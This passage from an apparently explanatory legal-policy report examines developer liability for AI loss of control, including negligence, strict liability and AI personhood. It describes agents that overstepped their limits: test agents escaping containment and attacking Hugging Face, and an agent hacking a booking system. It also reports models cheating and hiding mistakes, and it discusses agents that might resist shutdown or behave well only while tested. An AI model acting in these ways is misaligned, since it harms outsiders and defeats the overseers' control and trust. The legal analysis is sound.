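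### What developers know

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Russell and colleagues cite these commitments as evidence that companies already accept the need for testing. The commitments are also evidence that the developers knew of such risks. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had learned to cheat and to hide their own mistakes, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026).

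A developer can know that a system is dangerous in general without knowing about a particular danger. This may matter little in a negligence case, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known. It matters more in a criminal case, where the prosecutor must often prove what a particular person actually knew. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (Baker, 2026) that AI companies are failing to control a product "they know to be dangerous", but a prosecutor would have to show who knew and exactly what they knew.

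Liability that depends only on what a developer actually knew could reward the less careful company. A developer that tests whether its models obstruct shutdown, and publishes the results, creates evidence that claimants can use against it, while one that never runs the tests has no such results to disclose. A rule that also covers what a developer should have discovered removes much of the advantage of not testing.

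### Who is best placed to prevent the harm

Russell and colleagues argue that somebody always bears the cost of an accident, and that this should be "the actors best placed to prevent the harm". The idea is well established in the economics of law. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply.

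Who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost depends on what went wrong. Suppose 1,000 firms use an office agent whose stop function is unreliable. If each firm had to build its own cut-off switch for $10,000, the total cost would be $10 million, whereas the developer could repair the stop function for $2 million. Now suppose that one firm has given its agent unnecessary access to the backups. The firm can correct this in minutes, and the developer may have no way of knowing about it.

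*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert opinion, with 272 participants from several countries. For most risks, they assigned primary accountability to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. According to the study, one model can enable many kinds of harm, so a single improvement to it can reduce many risks, while deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the most severe harms. But the experts were judging who should address the risks, which is a separate question from who should pay after an accident. Assigning accountability to regulators, for example, does not imply that they should pay damages.

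Some opponents of SB 1047 wanted all liability to fall on the "application layer", the businesses that turn a model into a product or put it to use. Deployers influence what an agent can do, and current law does not settle how to divide responsibility. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, said in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) that it remains unclear whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Russell and colleagues accept that deployers should answer for the risks they impose, but reject the idea that developers should have no responsibility.

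The case for developer liability is stronger when a system resists control than when a person misuses it. When an agent ignores a deployer's stop command, the deployer has already used the control that the developer provided.

### The people who are harmed

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer lost only a place in a class, but hadn't agreed to anything and didn't benefit from the agent. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July, with far more at stake.

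People impose risks on strangers all the time, for example by driving, so lack of consent alone cannot justify liability in every case. In a 1972 article, *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal theorist George Fletcher argued that people must generally tolerate a risk that they also impose on others, as drivers do when they expose one another to roughly equal risks. In his view, a person who creates a much greater risk than they face in return should pay for the harm it causes. By this test, if an escaped agent deletes someone's records, that person has a good claim, because ordinary computer users do not impose a comparable risk on AI developers.

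The case for holding developers responsible is weaker when a customer is harmed. A firm that buys an office agent benefits from it, can read the warnings and may accept some risk in return for a lower price. But customers cannot accept a risk that nobody has told them about, so this reasoning is less convincing if the developer hid test results.

### From the premises to the conclusion

The five premises, if true, support making developers pay a substantial share of the cost, but they do not show that developers should pay all of it. They also do not determine whether a careful developer should pay, or how to divide the cost when a deployer was also careless.

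A society could also compensate people without making developers pay. New Zealand's public scheme compensates people for accidental injuries and, in return, largely prevents them from suing. With a similar fund for harm from AI, claimants would not have to prove which agent did what. But the fund would give developers little reason to make their systems safer unless they contributed in proportion to the danger of those systems.

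Russell and colleagues also overstate the case when they write that if the prospect of liability persuades a developer not to release a model, it can only be because the developer itself believes the risk of catastrophe is too high. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, bring the public another $5 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in expected harm. The total benefit is three times the harm, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion by releasing the model. Fear of mistaken verdicts could also deter a release. This objection applies less to SB 1047 than to strict liability, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have owed damages under the bill.

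Holding executives personally responsible also requires that they knew of the danger or had the power to prevent the harm. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, meets this requirement by limiting the proposal to executives who knowingly put the public at risk. The argument that prevention is cheap applies mostly to the company, because the company pays for testing, monitoring and secure computers.

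People also disagree about whether the law should do more than hold developers liable. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also signed the academics' letter, agrees in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that companies must pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is an argument against regulation. He thinks liability achieves little without suitable regulation. The attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support, because a rule requiring prompt disclosure would have made a lawsuit easier.

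### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person understood what was happening and could control it. The maker of an ordinary machine, who decides how it works, usually meets this condition. A learning machine changes its own behaviour as it gains experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for behaviour they could not predict. He considered giving up learning machines, but thought this was unrealistic.

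The usual reply is that developers should be judged on their earlier decisions. A developer may be unable to predict what an agent will do on a particular day, but it chose to train the agent, connect it to other computers and let it run, knowing that it could not predict the agent's behaviour. Releasing something you know you cannot control is a decision, and other people can judge whether it was reasonable. Bengio and colleagues applied the same reasoning to liability in 2024.

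This reply only partly closes the gap. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, isolates it well, monitors it and acts on every warning, and the model still escapes by a route nobody had imagined. If the decision to run it was reasonable, it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame. A court can still order the developer to pay, since compensation does not always depend on blame. In such cases, the responsibility gap becomes an argument for strict liability.

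Punishment is harder to justify in such a case. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argued in a 2016 article that increasing automation would create a "retribution gap". People would want to punish someone for a serious harm, but there would be no suitable person. Prosecutors might then satisfy public anger by charging a convenient defendant, such as a junior engineer who was on duty.

The gap can also result from how a company is organised. Several groups of OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the July attack, and each person may have made only a small mistake. Making the company the defendant deals with much of this problem. A company can also be at fault for failing to pass warnings to people who can act on them.

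### Legal standing for AI systems

If the difficulty is that an AI system cannot be held liable for harm, one solution is to change the law so that it can be. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving some future AI systems legal rights to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims. Their main aim is to prevent conflict between people and highly capable AI systems, and compensation for accidents is secondary.

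Their reasoning uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. Suppose people and a powerful AI system have conflicting goals, and each can either attack the other or leave it alone. For illustration, say that peace is worth 3 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5 to the attacker and leaves the victim with 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

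Salib and Goldstein argue that being able to trade can change this result. If contracts and property rights make continued peace worth 6 to each side, neither side does better by attacking a peaceful partner for 5. Peace is then stable as long as each side expects the other to keep it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the rights make peace more likely but do not guarantee it. The argument also depends on people having something the system wants and on the system believing they will keep their promises.

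An AI system that owned property could in theory be another defendant for accident victims to sue, but it would often be a poor one. A developer could give the system very little money and then tell claimants to sue it, much as a parent company might place a dangerous business in a subsidiary with few assets. A system that had escaped human control might hide its money. An order to pay would deter the system only if it cared about losing money. Developers usually do care, and they can also change how they train the next model.

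Giving AI legal standing need not remove the developer's liability, just as a company's legal personality does not protect its directors from liability for their own wrongs. Salib also signed the academics' letter supporting SB 1047, and wanting developers to pay now is consistent with considering rights for more advanced systems later.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons, and an Ohio bill from 2025 contains a similar clause. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* states that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that developers should not design systems that would deserve it. It would also prevent deployers from using AI to avoid liability.

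These clauses address a real concern that companies will shift blame to their machines, but they are not essential for that purpose. California's rule against pleading that an AI system caused harm autonomously addresses the same tactic without mentioning personhood. A ban on personhood also does not settle whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay. More importantly, it would block the kind of trade that Salib and Goldstein hope would keep the peace. Legislatures could repeal such a ban if AI systems later gave them good reasons to, though Salib and Goldstein's argument suggests that it would be safer to act before a conflict began.

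### Prohibition as an alternative to liability

Liability usually lets a developer decide whether to take a risk and makes it pay for any harm that results. This is not enough if a single failure could cause irreversible harm or more damage than any company could pay for. Some researchers therefore want governments to prohibit certain systems.

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell made this argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They were concerned with "long-term planning agents", which developers train to choose actions that will earn the most reward over a long period. Even if it had no dislike of people, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind might find that the best way to secure its reward was to stop them from switching it off, withholding the reward or otherwise interfering.

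Safety tests might not solve the problem. A test that gives a very capable agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous, but if the opportunity isn't real, the agent might recognise this and behave well until a real one arises. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to make them. Three of the five, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, also co-wrote the paper that *Science* published the following month calling for developer liability. The two proposals are compatible because the ban would apply to a narrow class of systems and liability to harm from the rest.

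The two approaches also appear together in other statements. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license or halt the development of systems that could evade human control. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. It also opposes designing systems that can resist shutdown.

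Prohibition has serious drawbacks. A ban on a useful system denies people its benefits, and developers in countries without a ban could continue. It would also be hard to define which systems to ban. A limit based on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable systems with less of it, and a limit based on dangerous abilities depends on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

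A ban might not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The model's agents escaped their test environment, but there is no public evidence that it resisted being switched off. Whether a ban applied would have depended on how much capability regulators decided to tolerate. They would also have needed to know what OpenAI was running on its own computers.

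## Negligence: what counts as reasonable care when control is uncertain

A claimant suing a developer for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. After a loss of control, breach is likely to be the most disputed element. The claimant must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken, but nobody knows how to guarantee control of the most capable systems, and courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care involves. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

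### The Hand formula

The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. To decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

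B < P × L

Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so a precaution's burden (B) should be compared with the expected harm it avoids. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 3% to 1% by spending $20 million on better containment for a risky experiment. The expected harm would fall from $60 million to $20 million. The precaution costs $20 million and avoids $40 million of expected harm, so omitting it is negligent.

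If the developer pays for the containment, a 1% chance of the harm remains, with an expected cost of $20 million. If the only way to remove that risk would cost another $30 million, the developer can leave the risk in place without being negligent, and the victims bear the loss if the harm occurs. The central dispute between negligence and strict liability is whether victims should bear that loss.

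The formula is less exact than it looks. In this example, spending $20 million on containment is justified only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than one percentage point. The claimant's expert might estimate two points and the developer's expert half a point, with no long record of accidents to check them against. In practice, judges seldom ask juries to do the calculation. They tell jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the lawyers argue about costs and risks in ordinary language.

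### How courts find the standard of care

Industry custom is the usual starting point. If most frontier developers monitor their hacking tests while the tests are running, a developer that does not will need a good explanation. Voluntary standards can also be evidence of reasonable practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that courts could treat the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, this way even though no company has to follow it. A companion document to the framework suggests that companies have a plan to halt work on a generative AI system that poses an unacceptable risk. Using evidence from 2024, the paper says many developers appear to have no such plan and so may already be in breach of their duty of care. To establish liability, a claimant would also have to prove that having a plan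 would have prevented the harm.

A company's own safety policy shows what it considered necessary and practical. Courts generally admit such policies as evidence but do not treat every departure from them as negligence, since that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. Even so, a developer that promised to stop a test after an escape, and then let it run, would struggle to defend that decision to a jury. The Midas Project, a watchdog, has accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

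Expert witnesses matter more where custom is new and written standards are vague. They can tell a jury which monitoring tools existed at the time, what those tools cost and whether they would have caught the problem.

Violating a safety statute can be nearly enough to establish negligence. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Compliance is less decisive, because courts typically treat it as necessary but not sufficient, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. They also note that most viable tort claims settle before judgment and that the rest can take years, so judges may be slow to define reasonable care for AI.

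### What California and New York require

California's legislature tried to define reasonable care in 2024 with SB 1047. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill's two main parts would have required developers to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". If they failed and such a harm occurred, the Attorney General could have sued them for damages. The paper notes that the duty of reasonable care may only have spelled out what negligence law already required.

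SB 1047 would also have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy under their control. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if somebody knows of a reason to use it, and nobody at OpenAI knew of one during the attack on Hugging Face.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature passed a narrower law, *SB 53* (2025), which omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and general duty of care. *SB 53* defines catastrophic risk to include the risk of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. The framework must cover models that the company uses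 only internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. These developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks. The law lets them decide which safeguards are good enough.

Amendments to California's AI safety bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold.

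New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions and also requires large developers to follow a published framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, says the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The main differences are timing and penalties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
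| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Victims of an escaped system cannot use either law to claim compensation. Only the Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, although employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that it creates no private right to sue. However, both laws preserve existing rights, including the right to sue for negligence.

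A victim could also use a violation of SB 53 as evidence of negligence. Suppose a developer's published framework promises that staff will monitor every risky experiment, but an unmonitored agent escapes and wipes a small hospital's records. The hospital could argue that the broken promise violated SB 53, so the court should presume negligence. The developer would reply that the legislature meant SB 53 to prevent catastrophes, not losses like one hospital's records. That reply might defeat the presumption, but the jury could still consider the broken promise.

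The penalties alone give large developers little reason to spend heavily on safety. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would not justify the $20 million containment in the earlier example, but possible liability for a $2 billion harm would.

Negligence law also covers models that the statutes miss, because a developer owes a duty of care however much computation it used. Like SB 1047, both statutes apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise such thresholds because training computation is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. They say that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold, although it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

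### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. The standard British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a lamp fell in while a boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. American courts generally take a similar approach.

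The outcome of a case about an AI agent may depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nobody would have predicted that hundreds of agents would exploit an unknown flaw and attack a model-sharing platform to find out how they were being graded. Hugging Face's lawyers could describe the harm more broadly and argue that an agent instructed to hack might foreseeably hack something outside its test. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and warn that judges sometimes declare a harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

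Published warnings make the broader description easier to defend. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escaping through a weakness in the company's containment. They thought the company could be liable for failing to take precautions. In another example, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, a harm they considered at least arguably foreseeable. Since July 2026, developers running similar tests have had a real case to learn from, so they will find it much harder to say that an escape was unimaginable.

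### Reasonable care without assured control

Developers can be negligent even though no method guarantees control, just as surgeons can be negligent even though they cannot guarantee that a patient will survive an operation. Some precautions do not require a developer to fully understand its model. Staff can disconnect a test from the internet, remove passwords the agents do not need, watch what the agents do and give someone clear authority to stop them.

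Delaying an experiment is also a precaution. Suppose a two-week delay to improve containment would cost $5 million, and an escape could cause $500 million in harm. Under the Hand formula, the developer should wait if the improvements would lower the chance of an escape by more than one percentage point.

A plaintiff would find it much harder to argue that the developer should never have run the experiment, because the court would have to value everything the developer could have learned from it, including how to make later models safer. Judges and juries are better at deciding how carefully a company did something than whether it should have done it at all.

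### Whether a whole industry can be negligent

California is suing OpenAI over a problem that OpenAI has said every major AI laboratory faces. A court could accept that claim and still find OpenAI negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Working radio receivers would have warned the crews of the weather, but few tugs carried them. The court held the tugs' owners responsible because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Learned Hand, who also wrote this decision, observed that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

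Courts have good reasons to give custom less weight in frontier AI than in older trades. A handful of companies set it while racing one another. Customers can demand safer products, but the strangers whose computers an agent might attack have no such influence. Evidence of custom would help OpenAI more if it showed that no affordable precaution would have worked.

Courts usually defer to custom more when they judge doctors and other professionals. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, has considered whether AI engineers should owe professional duties too. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argued that negligence law has the advantage of directing attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. His article *AI Malpractice* (2024) examined a professional standard, under which a court would compare an engineer's work with the customary practice of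 competent colleagues. This standard suits a field where experts disagree, because it allows more than one acceptable method. Choi thought the case for a professional standard was weaker for AI than for conventional software, partly because society did not yet depend on AI as much.

A professional duty to the public could help an engineer refuse an order to ignore a security alert. But a standard based on custom could protect engineers who follow a bad practice that all their colleagues share, the result the court avoided in the tugboat case. AI engineering also has no licensing body or agreed training that a court could use to decide what competence requires.

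### Evidence that only the developer holds

To prove carelessness, a claimant needs test results, logs and internal messages, nearly all of which belong to the developer. American courts let claimants demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but this process, called discovery, normally begins only after the claimant has filed a lawsuit. The claimant must therefore already know whom to sue and have enough facts to keep the judge from dismissing the case. State authorities can start sooner. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes the investigative subpoena California used to demand details of OpenAI's security before it sued.

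SB 53 offers private claimants limited help. The public cannot use California's records law to obtain incident reports or the summaries of internal risks. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years, which gives a claimant something specific to request in discovery. The law protects safety staff who report dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but does not mention staff who give the same information to a victim's lawyer.

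Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. The court did not make him prove what had gone wrong inside, because barrels seldom fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. A court could reason the same way about an escaped AI agent, since the developer alone controlled the test, but only if agents seldom escape from careful developers. The inference becomes weaker as experts argue more convincingly that nobody can assure control.

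The European Commission proposed another solution in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, but abandoned the proposal in 2025. Kierans and colleagues explain that courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about "high-risk" AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. EU law defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, for example in recruitment or law enforcement, so a system used in an internal hacking test might not have qualified. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give documents to the AI Office on request, but it gives injured people no similar access.

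Kierans and colleagues propose that developers record a model's intended abilities and expected risks before training, and then any unexpected abilities they discover and the safety measures they take. They say a developer should pause and assess an unexpected ability when it appears, and that each major release should have a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The proposal draws on aviation, where strict standards require developers to document software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it.

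They argue that good records also protect developers by proving that they took care. This is true if the records show that the developer acted on every warning. But if they show that staff noticed an escape and carried on, they would be the claimant's best evidence, so fear of lawsuits can discourage record-keeping as well as testing. A legal duty to keep records would therefore work better than voluntary record-keeping, especially if courts presumed that missing records would have shown a lack of care.

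### Applying the test to the July 2026 attack

In a negligence case over the attack on Hugging Face, the claimant's best argument would probably be that OpenAI did not use its commercial safeguards to monitor the test. Suppose running them would have cost $1 million and an escape would do $20 million of harm to outsiders. The safeguards would have been worth using if they lowered the chance of that harm by more than five percentage points. OpenAI itself found that they would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, which suggests they would have lowered it by much more. OpenAI could reply that an alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and that its staff had let the test continue after the alert in June, but it would then be admitting another mistake.

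The decision to resume testing on 7 July would also matter. OpenAI had repaired the weakness it knew about, but the agents escaped through a different one. A claimant could still argue that the test was meant to measure how well agents find and exploit weaknesses, so it was careless to rely on barriers that might contain undiscovered ones. A reasonable developer might have added a separate barrier or waited until it understood how the agents were communicating.

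The choice of tasks might also matter. Agents with tasks that no model had solved did most of the plotting, and the developer could easily have removed those tasks. However, an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, and the hardest tasks are the most useful for measuring a new model. The claimant would also have to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen that impossible tasks could lead to escapes. An agent's attack on an internal service in May, after it failed to complete its task offline, is some evidence for this.

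It remains unclear whether OpenAI had reason to expect harm to outsiders. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were already misusing third parties' resources. If the state proves this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that only its own systems seemed at risk.

Hugging Face has the clearest losses, but OpenAI could argue that they are purely financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income lost because of a gas leak that had not damaged their property. Hugging Face could respond that the agents broke into its servers, which is closer to property damage. It would have to prove what it actually lost, so its request for a $100 million commitment would not determine the award. If its poor security had contributed, the court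 would reduce the damages in proportion to its share of the fault, so a company that lost $5 million and was 20% at fault would receive $4 million.

Customers whose data or accounts the agents reached would also need to show a loss, and exposure alone is often not enough. People who were only put at risk have no negligence claim.

This may explain why the private lawsuit that did follow relies on a different law. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that is not among the reported victims, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to do so. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". According to Law360's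 *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Proving that OpenAI should have known would be enough for negligence, but probably not for this claim.

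## Strict liability: paying for harm without proof of fault

Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm its system causes. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm. The claimant still has to prove that the system caused a loss the law recognises, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. American law treats a few activities this way, including blasting with dynamite, and some law professors and campaigners want building frontier AI to be one of them.

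### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

In 1860, water from a new reservoir at a Lancashire mill broke into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners had left the work to contractors and had not been careless themselves. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords still made them pay. It ruled that people who bring onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes are liable for the harm if it does, at least if this is not a natural use of the land.

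English courts have since confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, though it might seem to suit an AI system that escapes from a test. Australia's High Court absorbed it into negligence in 1994. In the United States, it grew into strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. American judges look to the Restatements of Torts for the limits of this category. These are scholars' summaries of the law, which courts often adopt.

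The Second Restatement (1977) gives judges six factors to weigh:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is a matter of common usage
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement (2010) has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

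Under either version, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite knocks down a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove negligence.

### Whether frontier AI meets the tests

A court could fairly easily accept that a frontier model might do very serious harm, since California's SB 53 already addresses incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people. The likelihood of such harm is harder to show. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but the best-documented escape, the attack on Hugging Face, physically hurt nobody. By contrast, the judges who first applied strict liability to blasting had seen the injuries it caused.

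The best argument for applying strict liability to frontier AI is that care cannot eliminate the risk, because nobody knows how to guarantee control. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that strict liability fits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. However, courts consider whether care would have prevented this type of accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, reasoning that careful handling would have prevented the leak and that negligence law was therefore adequate. OpenAI could make the same argument about the July attack, since its commercial safeguards would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions, but it would then come close to admitting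 negligence.

Common usage is the hardest factor to apply. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so training them resembles blasting, which remains uncommon even though many people use the tunnels and quarries it creates. But the Third Restatement treats supplying electricity and gas as common usage, even where a single company does it, because the wires and pipes reach most homes. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI could compare itself to those utilities. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that dangerous abilities will spread as more developers learn to build them, which will weaken the argument for strict liability.

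Whether the activity counts as common may depend on how broadly the court describes it. "Developing AI" is common, or soon will be, but it is uncommon to run hundreds of unreleased agents on hacking tasks with the filters that block hacking switched off.

The location factor made sense for reservoirs and explosives, which mainly endanger people nearby. An agent with internet access can do damage anywhere, so the location of the data centre hardly matters. The last factor, value to the community, favours developers because frontier models have many uses. Neither factor appears in the Third Restatement's test.

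Another difficulty, according to Ramakrishnan, is that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell or distribute dangerous items. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a handgun, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to lie in the activity itself rather than in improper use. That requirement would help a developer whose customer misuses a model, but not one that runs its own model in a test. In 1967 a California appeals court held a rocket company strictly liable when ground vibrations from test-firing a motor damaged nearby property.

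A court would therefore probably refuse to call all frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, but it might well apply the label to certain experiments. Even then, Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering damages, because the Restatements' rules cover harm to people and physical property, while its known losses mostly concern data and the cost of repairing its systems.

### Weil's argument

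The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers. If a pet tiger bites someone, its owner has to pay for the harm, no matter how good the cage was. Weil argues that courts can and should treat the creation of powerful systems "that we do not understand" the same way.

Weil mainly criticizes negligence law because courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer carried out the usual training and tests, but not whether it should have deployed such a poorly understood system. If the best known methods are not good enough, a developer could follow all of them, cause a disaster and owe no damages.

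Strict liability would leave that decision to the developer, which knows more about its models than a judge or regulator, and make it pay if the decision turns out badly. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that only strict liability rewards developers for finding new safety methods. Under negligence law, a developer has little reason to invent a better precaution than the ones courts already expect. Under strict liability, it must pay for every escape, so it gains from any invention that prevents one.

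Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about how narrow negligence law is. He points to *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In his view, a jury could likewise find that a developer should not have released a model. He says he found no case in which an AI developer responded to a claim over a model's misaligned behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

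This is a good answer for the release of a plainly dangerous model. It is less convincing for experiments, because a jury would struggle to judge their value. Weil is therefore probably right that claimants would find it easier to win a case about a missed alert.

They also disagree about causation. Claimants who sue a developer for negligently skipping a safety test, for example, must show that the test would have changed what happened. Weil thinks this may be difficult because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, wrote that a jury could infer causation if a careless act had made a type of accident more likely and one then happened.

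Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that either judges or legislatures could establish strict liability. Weil prefers legislation because developers will change their behaviour only if they know about the liability in advance.

### The state bills

Rhode Island came closest to adopting Weil's approach. Representative Lauren Carson introduced *H 5224* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025) in the House, and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored similar legislation in the Senate. Gu said the Senate legislation focused on accidental harms that an AI system's user never intended, according to the local news site What's Up Newp (2025). Weil (2025) strongly supported the House bill in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*.

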